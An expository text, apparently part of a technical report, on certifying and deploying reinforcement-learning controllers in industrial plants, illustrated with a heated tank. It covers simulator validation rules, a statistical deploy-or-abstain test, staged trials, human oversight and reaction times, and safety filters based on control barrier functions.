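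The most detailed public procedure for manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible is in an annex to UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. The procedure was written for cars, but most of it would also work for a tank in a plant. The regulation's text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The manufacturer first checks that the program solves its equations correctly. It looks for coding errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and tries a wide range of inputs to see whether any produce unrealistic behaviour. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the inputs that affect the simulation's results most. If a 10% change in heat loss hardly affects the simulated temperature but a 10% change in heater power moves it by 5 °C, the tank's engineers should spend their time measuring the heater.

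The manufacturer then validates the simulation against physical tests. It chooses measures such as speed, braking time or detection rate, and sets thresholds for how closely the simulated results have to match the real ones. For example, an engineer could raise the heater from 40% to 60% on both the real and the simulated tank and compare the two temperature curves. The test scenarios should be varied enough to give confidence that the match will hold in untested scenarios.

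Some uncertainty always remains, and under the annex the manufacturer should work out how it affects the final result and add a safety margin. If the simulated peak temperature could be wrong by 4 °C and the limit is 80 °C, the policy should keep the temperature below 76 °C in simulation. An independent assessor audits the documents, may run tests, and can ask for a repeat if virtual and physical results differ too much.

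The annex uses "should" almost everywhere, so it is more a method than a set of hard limits. It even recommends that assessors not substitute their own judgment of staff expertise for the manufacturer's.

The new UN rules for fully automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must validate the driving system through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, so a good simulation result cannot replace physical tests. The EU already had its own approval rules for such vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

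The UN rules do not say how accurate a simulator must be. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* explains that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to document what each simulation tool is for, what it assumes and how large its errors are, and to explain any difference between simulated and real results. A tool's quality had to be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so has an interest in the subject, but his account fits the general approach of the drafts. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the working group described the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

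Authorities can check some claims with their own tests. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that would let even these confirmatory tests be virtual, as long as they stay within the scope of the simulation tools. An authority that used the manufacturer's simulator to run them would repeat the manufacturer's errors.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to assessing model credibility and finds them "largely declarative", meaning that they rely on what developers report about their own models and offer few ways to check it independently. This is a particular weakness when the model comes from an outside supplier. The approaches also assess models one at a time, but a vehicle simulator combines many models, and there is no settled method for deriving the credibility of the whole from that of its parts. A plant simulator has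 the same problem when the tank model comes from one company and the valve model from another.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, and it would apply to cars, not factories. Engineers who want a validated simulator for a plant have to set their own thresholds or use the ones they already apply to MPC models.

### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

A company that trusts its simulator still has to decide whether a particular policy is good enough to use outside it. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) turn that decision into a statistical test. They criticize scenario search, including the work by Feng's team, for finding failures without showing whether the policy is safe to deploy.

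The company first writes a "deployment contract" that specifies the conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure (5% in the experiments), the confidence setting for the statistics, and a fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the contract's conditions were normal and 30% were stressful, with sensor noise, delays and drift.

The method then runs the policy in the simulator and gives each run a score:

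score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and recovery time is a fraction of the run's length. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. With a violation rate of 0.1, a tail risk of 0.2 and a recovery time of 0.25, the score is 0.84 and the policy passes. The result depends heavily on the weights. A violation rate of 0.3 lowers the score by only 0.15, which isn't enough to fail a run by itself, so a plant where any violation is dangerous would need a stricter formula.

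Testing every combination of noise, delay and drift would take too many runs, so the method searches for the boundary between passing and failing. After 50 initial runs, it builds a statistical model of the score and uses it to choose the next condition to test. It favors conditions that are likely under the contract and where the predicted score is uncertain and close to 0.8. It runs few tests where the policy obviously passes or fails.

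A small neural network, the "certifier", turns the results into an estimate of how often the policy will fail under the contract. Such an estimate can be too low, so Jang and colleagues measured how badly the certifier underestimated the risk of 500 other policies whose failure rates they had worked out separately. They took a margin large enough to cover about 90% of those cases and added it to every new estimate. The decision then follows:

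- If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, deploy the policy.
- If the estimate alone is above 5%, reject it.
- Otherwise abstain, and run the plant on PID or MPC.

With a margin of 2%, a policy with an estimate of 1% would go into service, while an estimate of 4% would lead to abstention.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a simulator of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 controls. On average, 4.4% of the policies their method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. The method reached a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Its search for the boundary took 152 simulated runs, compared with 280 and 320 for two of the rival testing methods. Without the option to abstain, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 16.4%, so much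 of the benefit comes from abstaining.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest. It caps the policies that are both unsafe and approved at 10% of all candidates, not 10% of approved policies. If the method approved 20 of 100 policies and 10 of those 20 were unsafe, the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same pool as the 500 used for calibration. Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the things that break this assumption, and a team introduces that bias when it submits the best of its 50 training runs.

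A 5% failure limit also falls far short of any safety integrity level. A run at the simulated paper mill lasts eight hours, so a policy that just meets the limit fails once every 160 hours, about 600 times more often than SIL 1 permits. The comparison is a little unfair because most of these failures mean only that the paper is too heavy or too damp. Still, it shows that DEPLOY-RL is suitable for deciding whether a policy controls the process well enough, and that a separate safety system must still prevent accidents.

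The experiments also suggest how quickly simulated evidence becomes less reliable as conditions change. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% difference it was 19.4%, though repeated recalibration on new data reduced it to 9.2%. Both sets of conditions were simulated, so these figures do not measure the gap between a simulator and a real mill. A real mill could differ in ways that noise, delay and drift do not describe.

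Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and advise companies to combine the method with simulator validation, recalibration and shadow mode.

### Shadow mode, a limited trial and release

Shadow mode is the first step that uses the real plant, and the restriction permits it because the PID controllers still control the plant. Engineers can compare the policy's logged proposals with the PID controllers' commands and investigate every large difference. They can also feed those commands into the simulator and check whether it predicts the temperatures that followed.

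Shadow mode exposes sensor problems well, because the noise and delays are real, but it is much worse at exposing problems with the dynamics. If the policy proposes 70% heat and the PID controller applies 50%, the next reading reflects the 50%. The log therefore never contains the situations the policy's own actions would have led to, including the swinging temperatures in the thermometer example.

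The 3 ÷ n rule applies here too. Ninety days (2,160 hours) without a dangerous proposal gives an upper bound of about one dangerous proposal a month. That bound is far above the failure rate that any SIL allows.

The policy then acts for the first time, in a limited trial. A cautious version for the tank would let it control only the heater, within five percentage points of the PID controller's own setting, during day shifts with an operator at the screen. The engineers should write down in advance what ends the trial, such as a temperature above 65 °C or a difference of more than 3 °C from the simulator's prediction, because otherwise they are likely to find a reason to continue. If the trial goes well, they can widen the range in steps and compare the results of each step with the simulator's prediction. The second clause of the restriction now applies instead of the first, so the trial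 is allowed only if the company guarantees human oversight.

Release means that a named person approves one frozen version of the policy for normal operation. The record should list the policy, the simulator version that produced the evidence, and the conditions under which that evidence holds. If the plant gets a bigger heater, those conditions no longer apply and the policy goes back to the simulator. The policy should also go back if the temperature starts to drift from the prediction, since that may be the first sign of wear.

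A company could stop at any of these stages and still get some benefit. The four clauses specify which stages are allowed, but not the criteria a policy must meet to move to the next one. Without such criteria, either the policy stays in the simulator indefinitely or an impatient manager releases it.

### What "acceptably safe" could mean

When a policy is released, someone has to claim that it is safe enough. Bragg and Habli set out what such a claim would have to contain. Their top-level claim is that the RL system is "acceptably safe", and they insist on defining what counts as acceptable, what belongs to the system, and which environment it operates in before anyone tries to support that claim.

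The third definition is the one people tend to get wrong when they use simulation evidence. "The policy had no failures in 3 million hours" is a claim about the simulator. To apply it to the tank, the company needs a second argument that the simulator represents the tank, and the combined argument is only as strong as the weaker of the two.

Below the top claim, Bragg and Habli divide the system's operation into four situations: the system is in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one as it learns, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Each situation needs its own evidence, which they leave for others to supply. They had in mind systems that keep learning in service, where the change to a new configuration is the hardest part to defend. A frozen policy never makes that change, so the company doesn't have to defend it. The company still has to show that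 the policy is safe as released and that the switch to PID control works even if the temperature is already climbing.

They also want the system to detect trouble before an accident, through "leading indicators" that it is moving towards an unsafe state. For the tank, one indicator would be a growing difference between predicted and measured temperature. But they admit that choosing good indicators depends on understanding how the system behaves, which a neural network makes difficult.

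Whether a controller's risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Bragg and Habli point out that a wrong decision is not always dangerous, that people often struggle with safety decisions too, and that too many constraints could make a system less safe overall. A company that keeps RL in the simulator therefore accepts the risks of whatever runs the plant now. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, ordinary PID control was unsafe in 22.3% of cases, compared with 4.4% for their approved policies by the same measure. These simulated results may not hold in a real plant, but a company that demands evidence that a new controller is safe could reasonably ask for some about the old one.

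## Human oversight of a running control loop

The "guaranteed human oversight" in the second clause could mean three jobs on the heated tank. With approval, an operator accepts each new heater and valve setting before it takes effect. With supervision, the policy acts by itself while an operator watches and can take over. With review, an engineer reads the logs afterwards and decides whether the policy should stay in service.

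Suppose the policy calls for full heat with the inlet shut. Under approval, the heater stays off if the operator notices the mistake. Under supervision, the heater comes on and the operator has a few minutes to switch it off. Under review, an engineer tries to work out why the shutdown relay tripped, long after it happened.

### Four levels of autonomy

How much a person can do depends on how much the policy is allowed to do alone. The middle two of Adelard's four levels of autonomy are "advice" and "limited control."

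| Level | What the system does | Example on the tank | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives operators data or insight but suggests no action | Shows a temperature forecast for the next half hour | Every decision |
| Advice | Suggests actions that operators must actively accept | Proposes 70% heat and waits | Approval |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope | Sets the heater anywhere up to 50% | Supervision, with a veto |
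| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across interdependent systems | Runs the tank and the stages on either side of it, including start-up | Probably little more than review |

Adelard would leave the assurance of full autonomy until last. When a system has limited control, an assessor can list the ways an output can be wrong, such as too much heat or too little. A fully autonomous system can combine actions in more ways than anyone could list, so a monitor can't tell in advance whether a planned sequence is safe and can only react once the plant has reached an unsafe state. The people in charge may only be able to study trends and read logs, and the company may have to reduce the system's autonomy to give them adequate control.

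For nuclear sites, Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement is for a person to mediate all decisions, or at least the key ones. It also warns that this may not suit systems that make decisions rapidly, as many control loops do.

### How much time the person has

A car controller that acts every 20 milliseconds takes 50 actions a second, too many for a person to approve individually. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the controller takes 1.5 ÷ 0.02 = 75 actions in that time, and a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres.

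Supervision may still work, depending on how quickly a mistake becomes dangerous. Suppose a car is one metre from the edge of its lane and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If a steering error moves the car sideways at 0.2 m/s, the driver has five seconds and can correct it. At 1 m/s, the car leaves its lane half a second before the driver reacts. The 1.5-second reaction time assumes that the driver is watching the road.

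The tank is much slower. If its temperature drifts up by 0.5 °C a minute towards a limit 10 °C away, the operator has 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes. That is long enough to notice the trend, check a second thermometer, ask a colleague and switch back to PID control. The operator could even approve each action, since the policy acts only once a minute. But that would mean 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and most people would stop reading them within a few hours. It would be more sensible for the policy to propose setpoints once an hour for the operator to approve.

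Twenty minutes is also a generous figure, because it assumes a slow fault and an instant thermometer. A more careful estimate is:

time available = (distance to the limit ÷ rate of change) − sensor delay

If the thermometer sits three minutes downstream, the operator has 17 minutes. If the heater is stuck at full power and warms the water by 2 °C a minute, the operator has 10 ÷ 2 − 3 = 2 minutes. In that time the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the tank has to respond. A company should therefore calculate the time for the fastest fault it considers credible, even if most faults are slower.

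Some control loops run too fast for a person to intervene in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injection in a car engine. At 3,000 revolutions a minute, a four-stroke engine injects fuel into each cylinder 25 times a second. A driver can notice that the engine is running badly, but not in time to prevent a bad injection. Engineers control such systems by setting strict limits in advance and having software enforce them.

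| Loop | Can a person approve each action? | Can a person supervise? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank setpoints, once an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Tank heater and valve, once a minute | In principle, but not for a whole shift | Yes, if the fastest credible fault leaves enough time |
| Car steering, 50 times a second | No | Only for mistakes that take several seconds to become dangerous |
| Fuel injection or brake pressure | No | No |

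If "oversight" means approval, the second clause keeps learned policies out of nearly everything except slow supervisory control. If it means supervision, the clause also allows them in many process loops and some driving. Neither kind of oversight protects the fastest loops. A company that wants to keep RL out of those loops should say so explicitly, because people may be tempted to pretend they have met a condition that nobody can meet.

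### What the person needs besides time

An operator with enough time can still fail for want of something else. Effective oversight has five conditions:

- **Information:** the operator can see what the policy is doing and has an independent way to check it.
- **Time:** the operator can act before the harm occurs.
- **Competence:** the operator knows how the tank behaves and where the policy tends to go wrong.
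- **Authority:** the operator may switch the policy off without asking anyone, and won't get into trouble for the lost production.
- **A working manual mode:** the heater and valve respond to the operator or to the old PID controllers, and someone has tested this recently.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that earlier writers on automation treated controlling and monitoring as separate tasks. A policy can take over control and leave monitoring to a person. But readings that used to go to the operator now go to the policy, and an operator who no longer needs them gradually loses track of what the plant is doing and may not notice. The earlier writers mainly meant this loss of information when they described people as "out of the loop".

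Even an attentive operator may miss a wrong output because, as Adelard points out, it can be so plausible that it produces no visible symptom. For example, if the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the policy overheats the tank while the screen shows a steady 60 °C. The operator would need other evidence to detect this. CISA and its partner agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

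Competence suffers when people rely on a system too much. Adelard lists several causes of overreliance. Users may assume that a system works equally well in all conditions, or that it has taken into account everything they know. They may doubt their own ability to do a complex task. They may also trust a system because it used to be reliable, even though the plant has since changed. On the tank, an operator who has watched the policy perform perfectly for a year has good reason to trust it, but that record becomes a poor guide once limescale builds up on the heater.

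People can also rely on a system too little. Users who see early mistakes on easy tasks may lose confidence in it, and operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to compare false positives with the number of real faults. For example, a monitor that checks the tank policy once a minute and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks produces about 14 false alarms a day, or 432 in a 30-day month. If one real fault occurs in that month and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 433 is real, and the operator will probably dismiss it too.

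Loss of skill takes longer to show. The agencies warn that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Adelard wants operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. A good policy makes this harder because it leaves them little practice. After five years, some operators may never have controlled the tank. Regular manual shifts would help, but the company would lose some of the policy's benefit.

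An operator's authority to stop a control loop can exist only on paper. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to meet a formal requirement and are not designed to act on that person's judgement. An operator who has to explain every stoppage to the production manager will wait a little longer before pressing the stop button, and that delay may be too long when a tank leaves only two minutes to act.

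### Two experiments in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues studied people taking over from failed automation. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Of the four groups of 23, the first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well. The analysis covered 87 of the volunteers.

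Everyone faced three faults:

1. The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly.
3. The cooling failed and the reactor began to overheat, with a flood of alarms. The participant couldn't repair the fault and had to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant would supposedly have fixed it.

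Filtering the alarms made no significant difference to the error rate for the first two faults. In the alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms made fewer errors than the group without (p = 0.034, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time) and lasted longer before the temperature spiked. The result on errors is tentative because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on these two groups, and on average one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance.

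The 18 minutes are close to the 20 that the operator of the drifting tank has. Both groups had the same amount of time, but the way they received the alarms still seems to have affected their performance. Ample time is therefore necessary for supervision but doesn't show that supervision will work.

Operators in a real control room could do better or worse than the student volunteers. Experienced operators know their plant far better than the students knew the simulator, but the students had come to deal with faults, and the first two began a minute into the run. An operator who has watched a learned policy behave well for six months is less ready. The automation that failed was also conventional, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people spot the odd mistakes of a learned policy that is still running.

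In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied an AI assistant in advisory mode. Their 47 participants dealt with faults in simulated formaldehyde production, some with the assistant and some without. The assistant combined RL with a model built from expert knowledge, and recommended specific actions and settings. Abbas and colleagues report that it reduced perceived workload and increased situational awareness.

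This is encouraging for advisory mode, but the workload may be lower either because the advice made the task easier or because people stopped checking it. A test that includes some wrong advice would help tell these apart, and any company planning to rely on its operators' approval should run one with them.

Abbas and colleagues also propose an extended system that could request approval to automate the recovery when it predicts that the operator is likely to fail. The operator would then receive the request when least able to judge it.

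### What a company can guarantee

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", which regulations tend to confuse. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during operation, that prevent failures. They define oversight as either checking after the fact or the work of management and policy, which detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid them. They also recognise "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time, but it prevents harm only if that person also has a means of control.

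In these terms, approval is control, review is oversight, and supervision combines active oversight with control. A company could satisfy a demand for "human oversight" by having an engineer read the tank's logs every Monday. Those reviews might prevent later accidents, but they couldn't stop the tank from scalding someone on a Friday. Rules meant to prevent accidents should require human control and specify what the person must be able to stop.

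The word "guaranteed" causes more trouble. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for cases where nothing better exists, which multiplies three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose an operator is at the screen 95% of the time, notices 80% of dangerous faults and corrects 90% of those in time. The result is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

so nearly one dangerous fault in three gets through. These numbers are invented, but even 95% for all three would let through one fault in seven. A shutdown relay that fails once in 100 demands does far better, so an operator is no substitute for one.

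A company can guarantee some of the conditions for human oversight. It can pay for relief staff so that someone is always at the screen, give the operator written authority to stop the policy, and test the manual mode every month. It can also run drills to measure how often operators act in time. It cannot guarantee that a tired operator will notice a subtle problem at four in the morning. A company can therefore honestly use "guaranteed human oversight" to mean that these conditions are always in place, but not that the oversight always works.

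Manheim and Homewood don't accept the presence of a human in the loop as proof of meaningful supervision. They want a documented case that names the risk, the person's role, the assumptions that make the method of supervision feasible, the ways it could fail and the date of the next review. The assumptions need particular attention because they can stop being true without any change to the controller. One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs someone inside to take over in heavy rain. If a family starts using it to send the children to school alone, no one in the car can take over.

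### Article 14 and Principle 4

The EU AI Act asks for oversight that is effective rather than guaranteed. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, covers high-risk systems, whose duties do not apply yet. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

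- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

This list describes supervision more than approval. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally do so. A plant controller could therefore comply without anyone approving its actions. The last item is much easier to meet on the tank, where the safe state is having the heater off, than in a car, which must first reach a safe place to stop.

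*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the item on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The maker of a tank controller can warn about overreliance in the manual, but it can't control whether the plant has one operator watch 12 screens on a night shift, which probably matters more than the warning.

Principle 4 of the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It advises owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, log the inputs and outputs, and define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour. It also advises them to learn in which states the AI can fail and to meet regularly with vendors and operators to discuss its performance.

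The agencies want intervention points where AI changes control logic. Where AI only makes recommendations, they say operators can put these through the plant's existing change management, so a setpoint proposed by a policy would get the same scrutiny as an engineer's. Any AI should fail without disrupting critical operations, and the plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it. For the tank, this could be a single page by the screen on how to return to PID control.

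Neither text specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene. A company could follow both and still put an operator in charge of a loop that allows two minutes for an intervention that takes five, so the company has to calculate for itself whether the operator has enough time.

### Situations that no designer foresaw

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures are irrelevant, because a person is there to handle situations nobody planned for. This reply has good support. Amazu and colleagues note that plants don't usually automate recovery from safety alarms, because the possible causes vary so widely. Manheim and Homewood accept that some ongoing human involvement is necessary wherever nobody can fully define the limits in advance. CISA and its partners list the context operators provide as a benefit of keeping them involved.

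An operator can notice faults that a control policy misses. If a cleaner opens a bypass valve that isn't on the tank's drawings, the level falls, and the policy lets in more cold water and turns up the heater. An operator nearby would hear water running across the floor. If a loose thermometer wire makes the reading drop from 60 °C to 0 °C in a minute, almost anyone would realise that two metres of hot water can't cool that fast.

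The operator has extra information in the first case and general knowledge in the second. An operator in a control room 200 km away has only the general knowledge, so remote supervision loses part of the benefit of having a person involved. An engineer could program a check for the loose wire once somebody has thought of it. The case for human judgement therefore depends on faults that nobody has thought of yet, which no operator has practised handling.

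Experienced operators can use their judgement when something unforeseen happens. In a slow process, that is a good reason to keep them close to the equipment, even if the policy performs better on an ordinary day. The reason is much weaker for a car on a motorway, because judgement takes time and an unforeseen event may be over in two seconds. On loops that fast, people have to use their judgement beforehand, when they choose the limits and the fallback controller that will act without them.

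## Hard limits and fallback controllers around a learned policy

A company can also let a learned policy act only within limits that simpler components enforce. In control loops too fast for a person to intervene, these limits are the only protection while the policy runs. Engineers can verify the simpler components by ordinary methods because each is small and does one job.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats such enforcement as a complement to design, testing and verification, which cannot anticipate everything a learning-based system will encounter in operation. The table lists five designs, roughly from weakest to strongest, and a plant can combine them.

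| Design | What enters | What it checks | What happens on rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | The policy's proposed action | Whether each value lies in a fixed range | The nearest permitted value goes to the actuator |
| Setpoint limits | A proposed target for a conventional controller | Whether the target is in range and close enough to the last one | The conventional controller keeps the last accepted target |
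| Safety filter | The proposed action and the current measurements | Whether the action would break a limit, according to a model of the plant | The closest action that passes goes to the actuator |
| Fallback switching | The current state of the plant | Whether a fallback controller could still recover from here | The fallback controller takes over |
| Independent shutdown | A reading from a separate sensor | Whether the reading has passed a trip point | The equipment goes to a safe state until a person resets it |

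### Clipping and setpoint limits

On the heated tank, a clip might cap the net inflow (what comes in minus what drains out) at 0.10 m³ a minute. Adelard describes three ways to impose such a bound: the output format may be unable to express a larger number, conventional software may cap the value, or a physical stop may prevent the valve from opening further. The physical stop is the hardest to defeat, because no software fault can move it.

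A clip applies the same limit however full the tank is. Suppose the tank has a base of 2 m² and overflows at 3 m. A net inflow of 0.10 m³ over one minute raises the level by 5 cm, which is harmless at 2 m but fills the tank if the level is already 2.95 m. To be safe at every level, a fixed cap on net inflow would have to be zero, and the tank could then never fill.

With setpoint limits, the policy only proposes target levels for a PID controller. The company might accept targets between 1.5 and 2.5 m and changes of at most 10 cm at a time. PID loops can overshoot, so the range has to end well below the brim. If this loop overshoots by up to 20 cm, a target of 2.5 m still keeps the level at least 30 cm below the brim. The drawback is that the policy can't improve on the PID loop, which may be why the company wanted a learned policy in the first place.

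### A safety filter on the tank

A safety filter adjusts its limit to the state of the plant, usually with a control barrier function. This function of the state, h, is zero or negative when the plant is safe and positive when it is not. For the tank, h = level − 3 is enough, so at 2.8 m, h is −0.2.

For controllers that act in steps, Kushwaha and Biron give the condition that every action must meet:

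h(next step) ≤ (1 − η) × h(now)

The constant η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. With η at 0.1, the plant may close at most a tenth of its remaining distance to the limit in each step. If h is zero or negative now, it will stay zero or negative at every later step. h qualifies as a control barrier function only if at least one available action meets the condition in every state where the filter will operate. The tank meets this requirement as long as shutting the inlet stops the level from rising.

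A net inflow of q m³ raises the level by q ÷ 2 metres, so the condition becomes

(level + q ÷ 2) − 3 ≤ 0.9 × (level − 3)

which simplifies to

q ≤ 2 × 0.1 × (3 − level)

At 2 m, the filter permits 0.20 m³ a minute, so a request for 0.10 goes through unchanged. At 2.8 m, it permits only 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it cuts the same request to 0.04. The level then rises to 2.82 m, where the filter permits 0.036. If the policy keeps requesting 0.10, the gap between the level and the limit shrinks by a tenth each minute, so the level never reaches the limit.

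When a policy controls several actuators at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It finds the action closest to the policy's output among those that meet the condition.

If the level gauge reads 0.3 m low, it shows 2.5 m when the water is at 2.8 m. The filter then permits 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10 m³ a minute, which is the policy's full request. If the policy keeps requesting 0.10, the water reaches the brim in the fifth minute. The gauge then shows 2.7 m, so the filter still permits 0.06 m³ a minute, and 60 litres a minute spill onto the floor.

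Errors in the model also matter, some more than others. If the tank's cross-section is 1 m² instead of the assumed 2 m², the gap closes by a fifth each minute instead of a tenth, which is still safe. A wrong outflow figure is worse. If the filter assumes that 0.05 m³ drains away each minute but a partly blocked drain passes only 0.02 m³, a tank at 2.8 m can overflow in the ninth minute. If the inlet valve sticks at a position that gives a net inflow of 0.10 m³ a minute, the same tank overflows in four minutes whatever the filter commands.

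The inequality therefore guarantees the limit only if the tank's gauge, drain and valve behave as the filter assumes. An engineer relying on it has to show that they do, or add a margin for the errors. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.3 m, the formula should use 2.7 in place of 3.

### What the mathematics proves

A barrier function keeps the plant out of danger but does not make it settle at its target. A tank can satisfy the barrier condition at every step while its level keeps drifting between 1 m and 2.9 m. To show that a plant settles, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V by enough, the plant approaches the target. V is a control Lyapunov function if there is always an available action that lowers it.

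Finding a suitable V is harder than it looks. An obvious candidate for the tank is the squared error from the reward, without the minus sign:

V = (temperature − 60)² + 100 × (level − 2)²

In the earlier refilling example, the tank starts at 1.7 m and 60 °C, so V is 9. Refilling is the better plan, but the cold water raises V to 17 in the first minute. A filter that required V to fall every minute would block the refill. If the weight on the level is 1,000 instead of 100, V goes from 90 to 26 to 4, and the filter allows the refill. Kushwaha and Biron find that researchers often choose functions like V case by case, and list systematic guidance for choosing them as an open problem.

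According to their review, a barrier filter gives a hard guarantee if engineers know the plant's equations, the action enters those equations linearly, and the optimisation has a solution. If a program has to learn the equations from data, the guarantee usually becomes probabilistic and holds only while the estimates of the learning error are right.

The optimisation may have no solution when two limits conflict. Suppose the heater is stuck on, and the water is at 79 °C with a limit of 80 °C. Cooling it takes a lot of cold water, but at 2.95 m the level filter permits only 0.01 m³ a minute. A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter break a limit but adds a penalty to the optimisation when it does. Kushwaha and Biron warn that this replaces strict safety with a penalty that someone has to tune, and that it may hide errors in the model. The engineers should decide in advance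 which limit to relax. Here it should probably be the level limit, since letting warm water overflow is better than letting the tank boil.

The number of state variables is another obstacle. According to the review, methods that check a Lyapunov function point by point on a grid can handle up to about eight, and methods that train a neural network to serve as the function can handle up to about a hundred. The tank has two, or a few more if the state includes past readings.

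### Constraints in training and constraints at run time

Engineers can also try to train a policy to respect limits instead of filtering its actions. They might subtract 1,000 from the reward whenever the simulated tank overflows, or train the policy to keep its average violations below a set threshold. Neither method needs a model of the plant at run time. The policy can also learn to slow the filling well before the tank is full. Without this training, a filter has to correct the same unsafe actions repeatedly.

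A constraint that holds only on average still allows an occasional large violation. Kushwaha and Biron distinguish this kind of constraint from one that limits the probability of any violation during a run, and from one that must hold at every step. Only the last is what people usually mean by a hard limit.

On simple benchmarks such as balancing a pole on a cart, studies of hard filters typically report violation rates of zero or nearly zero in deployment, while studies that put the constraint into the reward report 1–10%. According to the review, these rates should not be compared directly because the studies used different tasks, constraints and measures.

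The review recommends soft constraints in training and a hard filter in operation. A filter can also run during training, and on two benchmarks this reportedly cut the number of samples needed by 30–60%. However, it can distort learning because the plant receives a different action from the one the policy chose. A tank policy trained behind a filter might never learn to avoid requesting 0.10 at 2.9 m. Engineers should therefore run the finished policy in the simulator with the filter off. If the tank overflows constantly, the policy is relying on the filter to prevent overflows, and a faulty gauge would be much more dangerous than it appears in tests with the filter on.

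### Repairing a certificate when the limits change

Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a frozen policy respects a limit without any filter. The proof uses a barrier certificate, which is a function that is zero or negative wherever the plant may start, is positive in every unsafe state, and meets a step condition like the filter's under the policy's actions. For the tank, level − 3 would be a certificate if the policy never requested more than the filter would have permitted. For harder systems, researchers train a neural network as the certificate and check it with formal methods.

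Such a proof covers only the unsafe states listed beforehand. If an inspector finds a crack in the tank at 2.4 m, an engineer can change the 3 in the filter's formula to 2.4, but a neural certificate has no such number to change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to repair a neural certificate without starting again.

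The method draws a box around the new unsafe region and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate, which already works elsewhere. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both inside the box. A final check covers every way into and out of the box. Repair was impossible on all four test systems with boxes at 60% of the default size, and it took much longer with very large boxes.

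Lv's team tested the method on four simulated systems, including a pendulum, and added five obstacles to each. The method succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining from scratch did not finish within the two-hour limit in 17 of them. In the other three, the repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining, with a range of about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired systems earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original policy.

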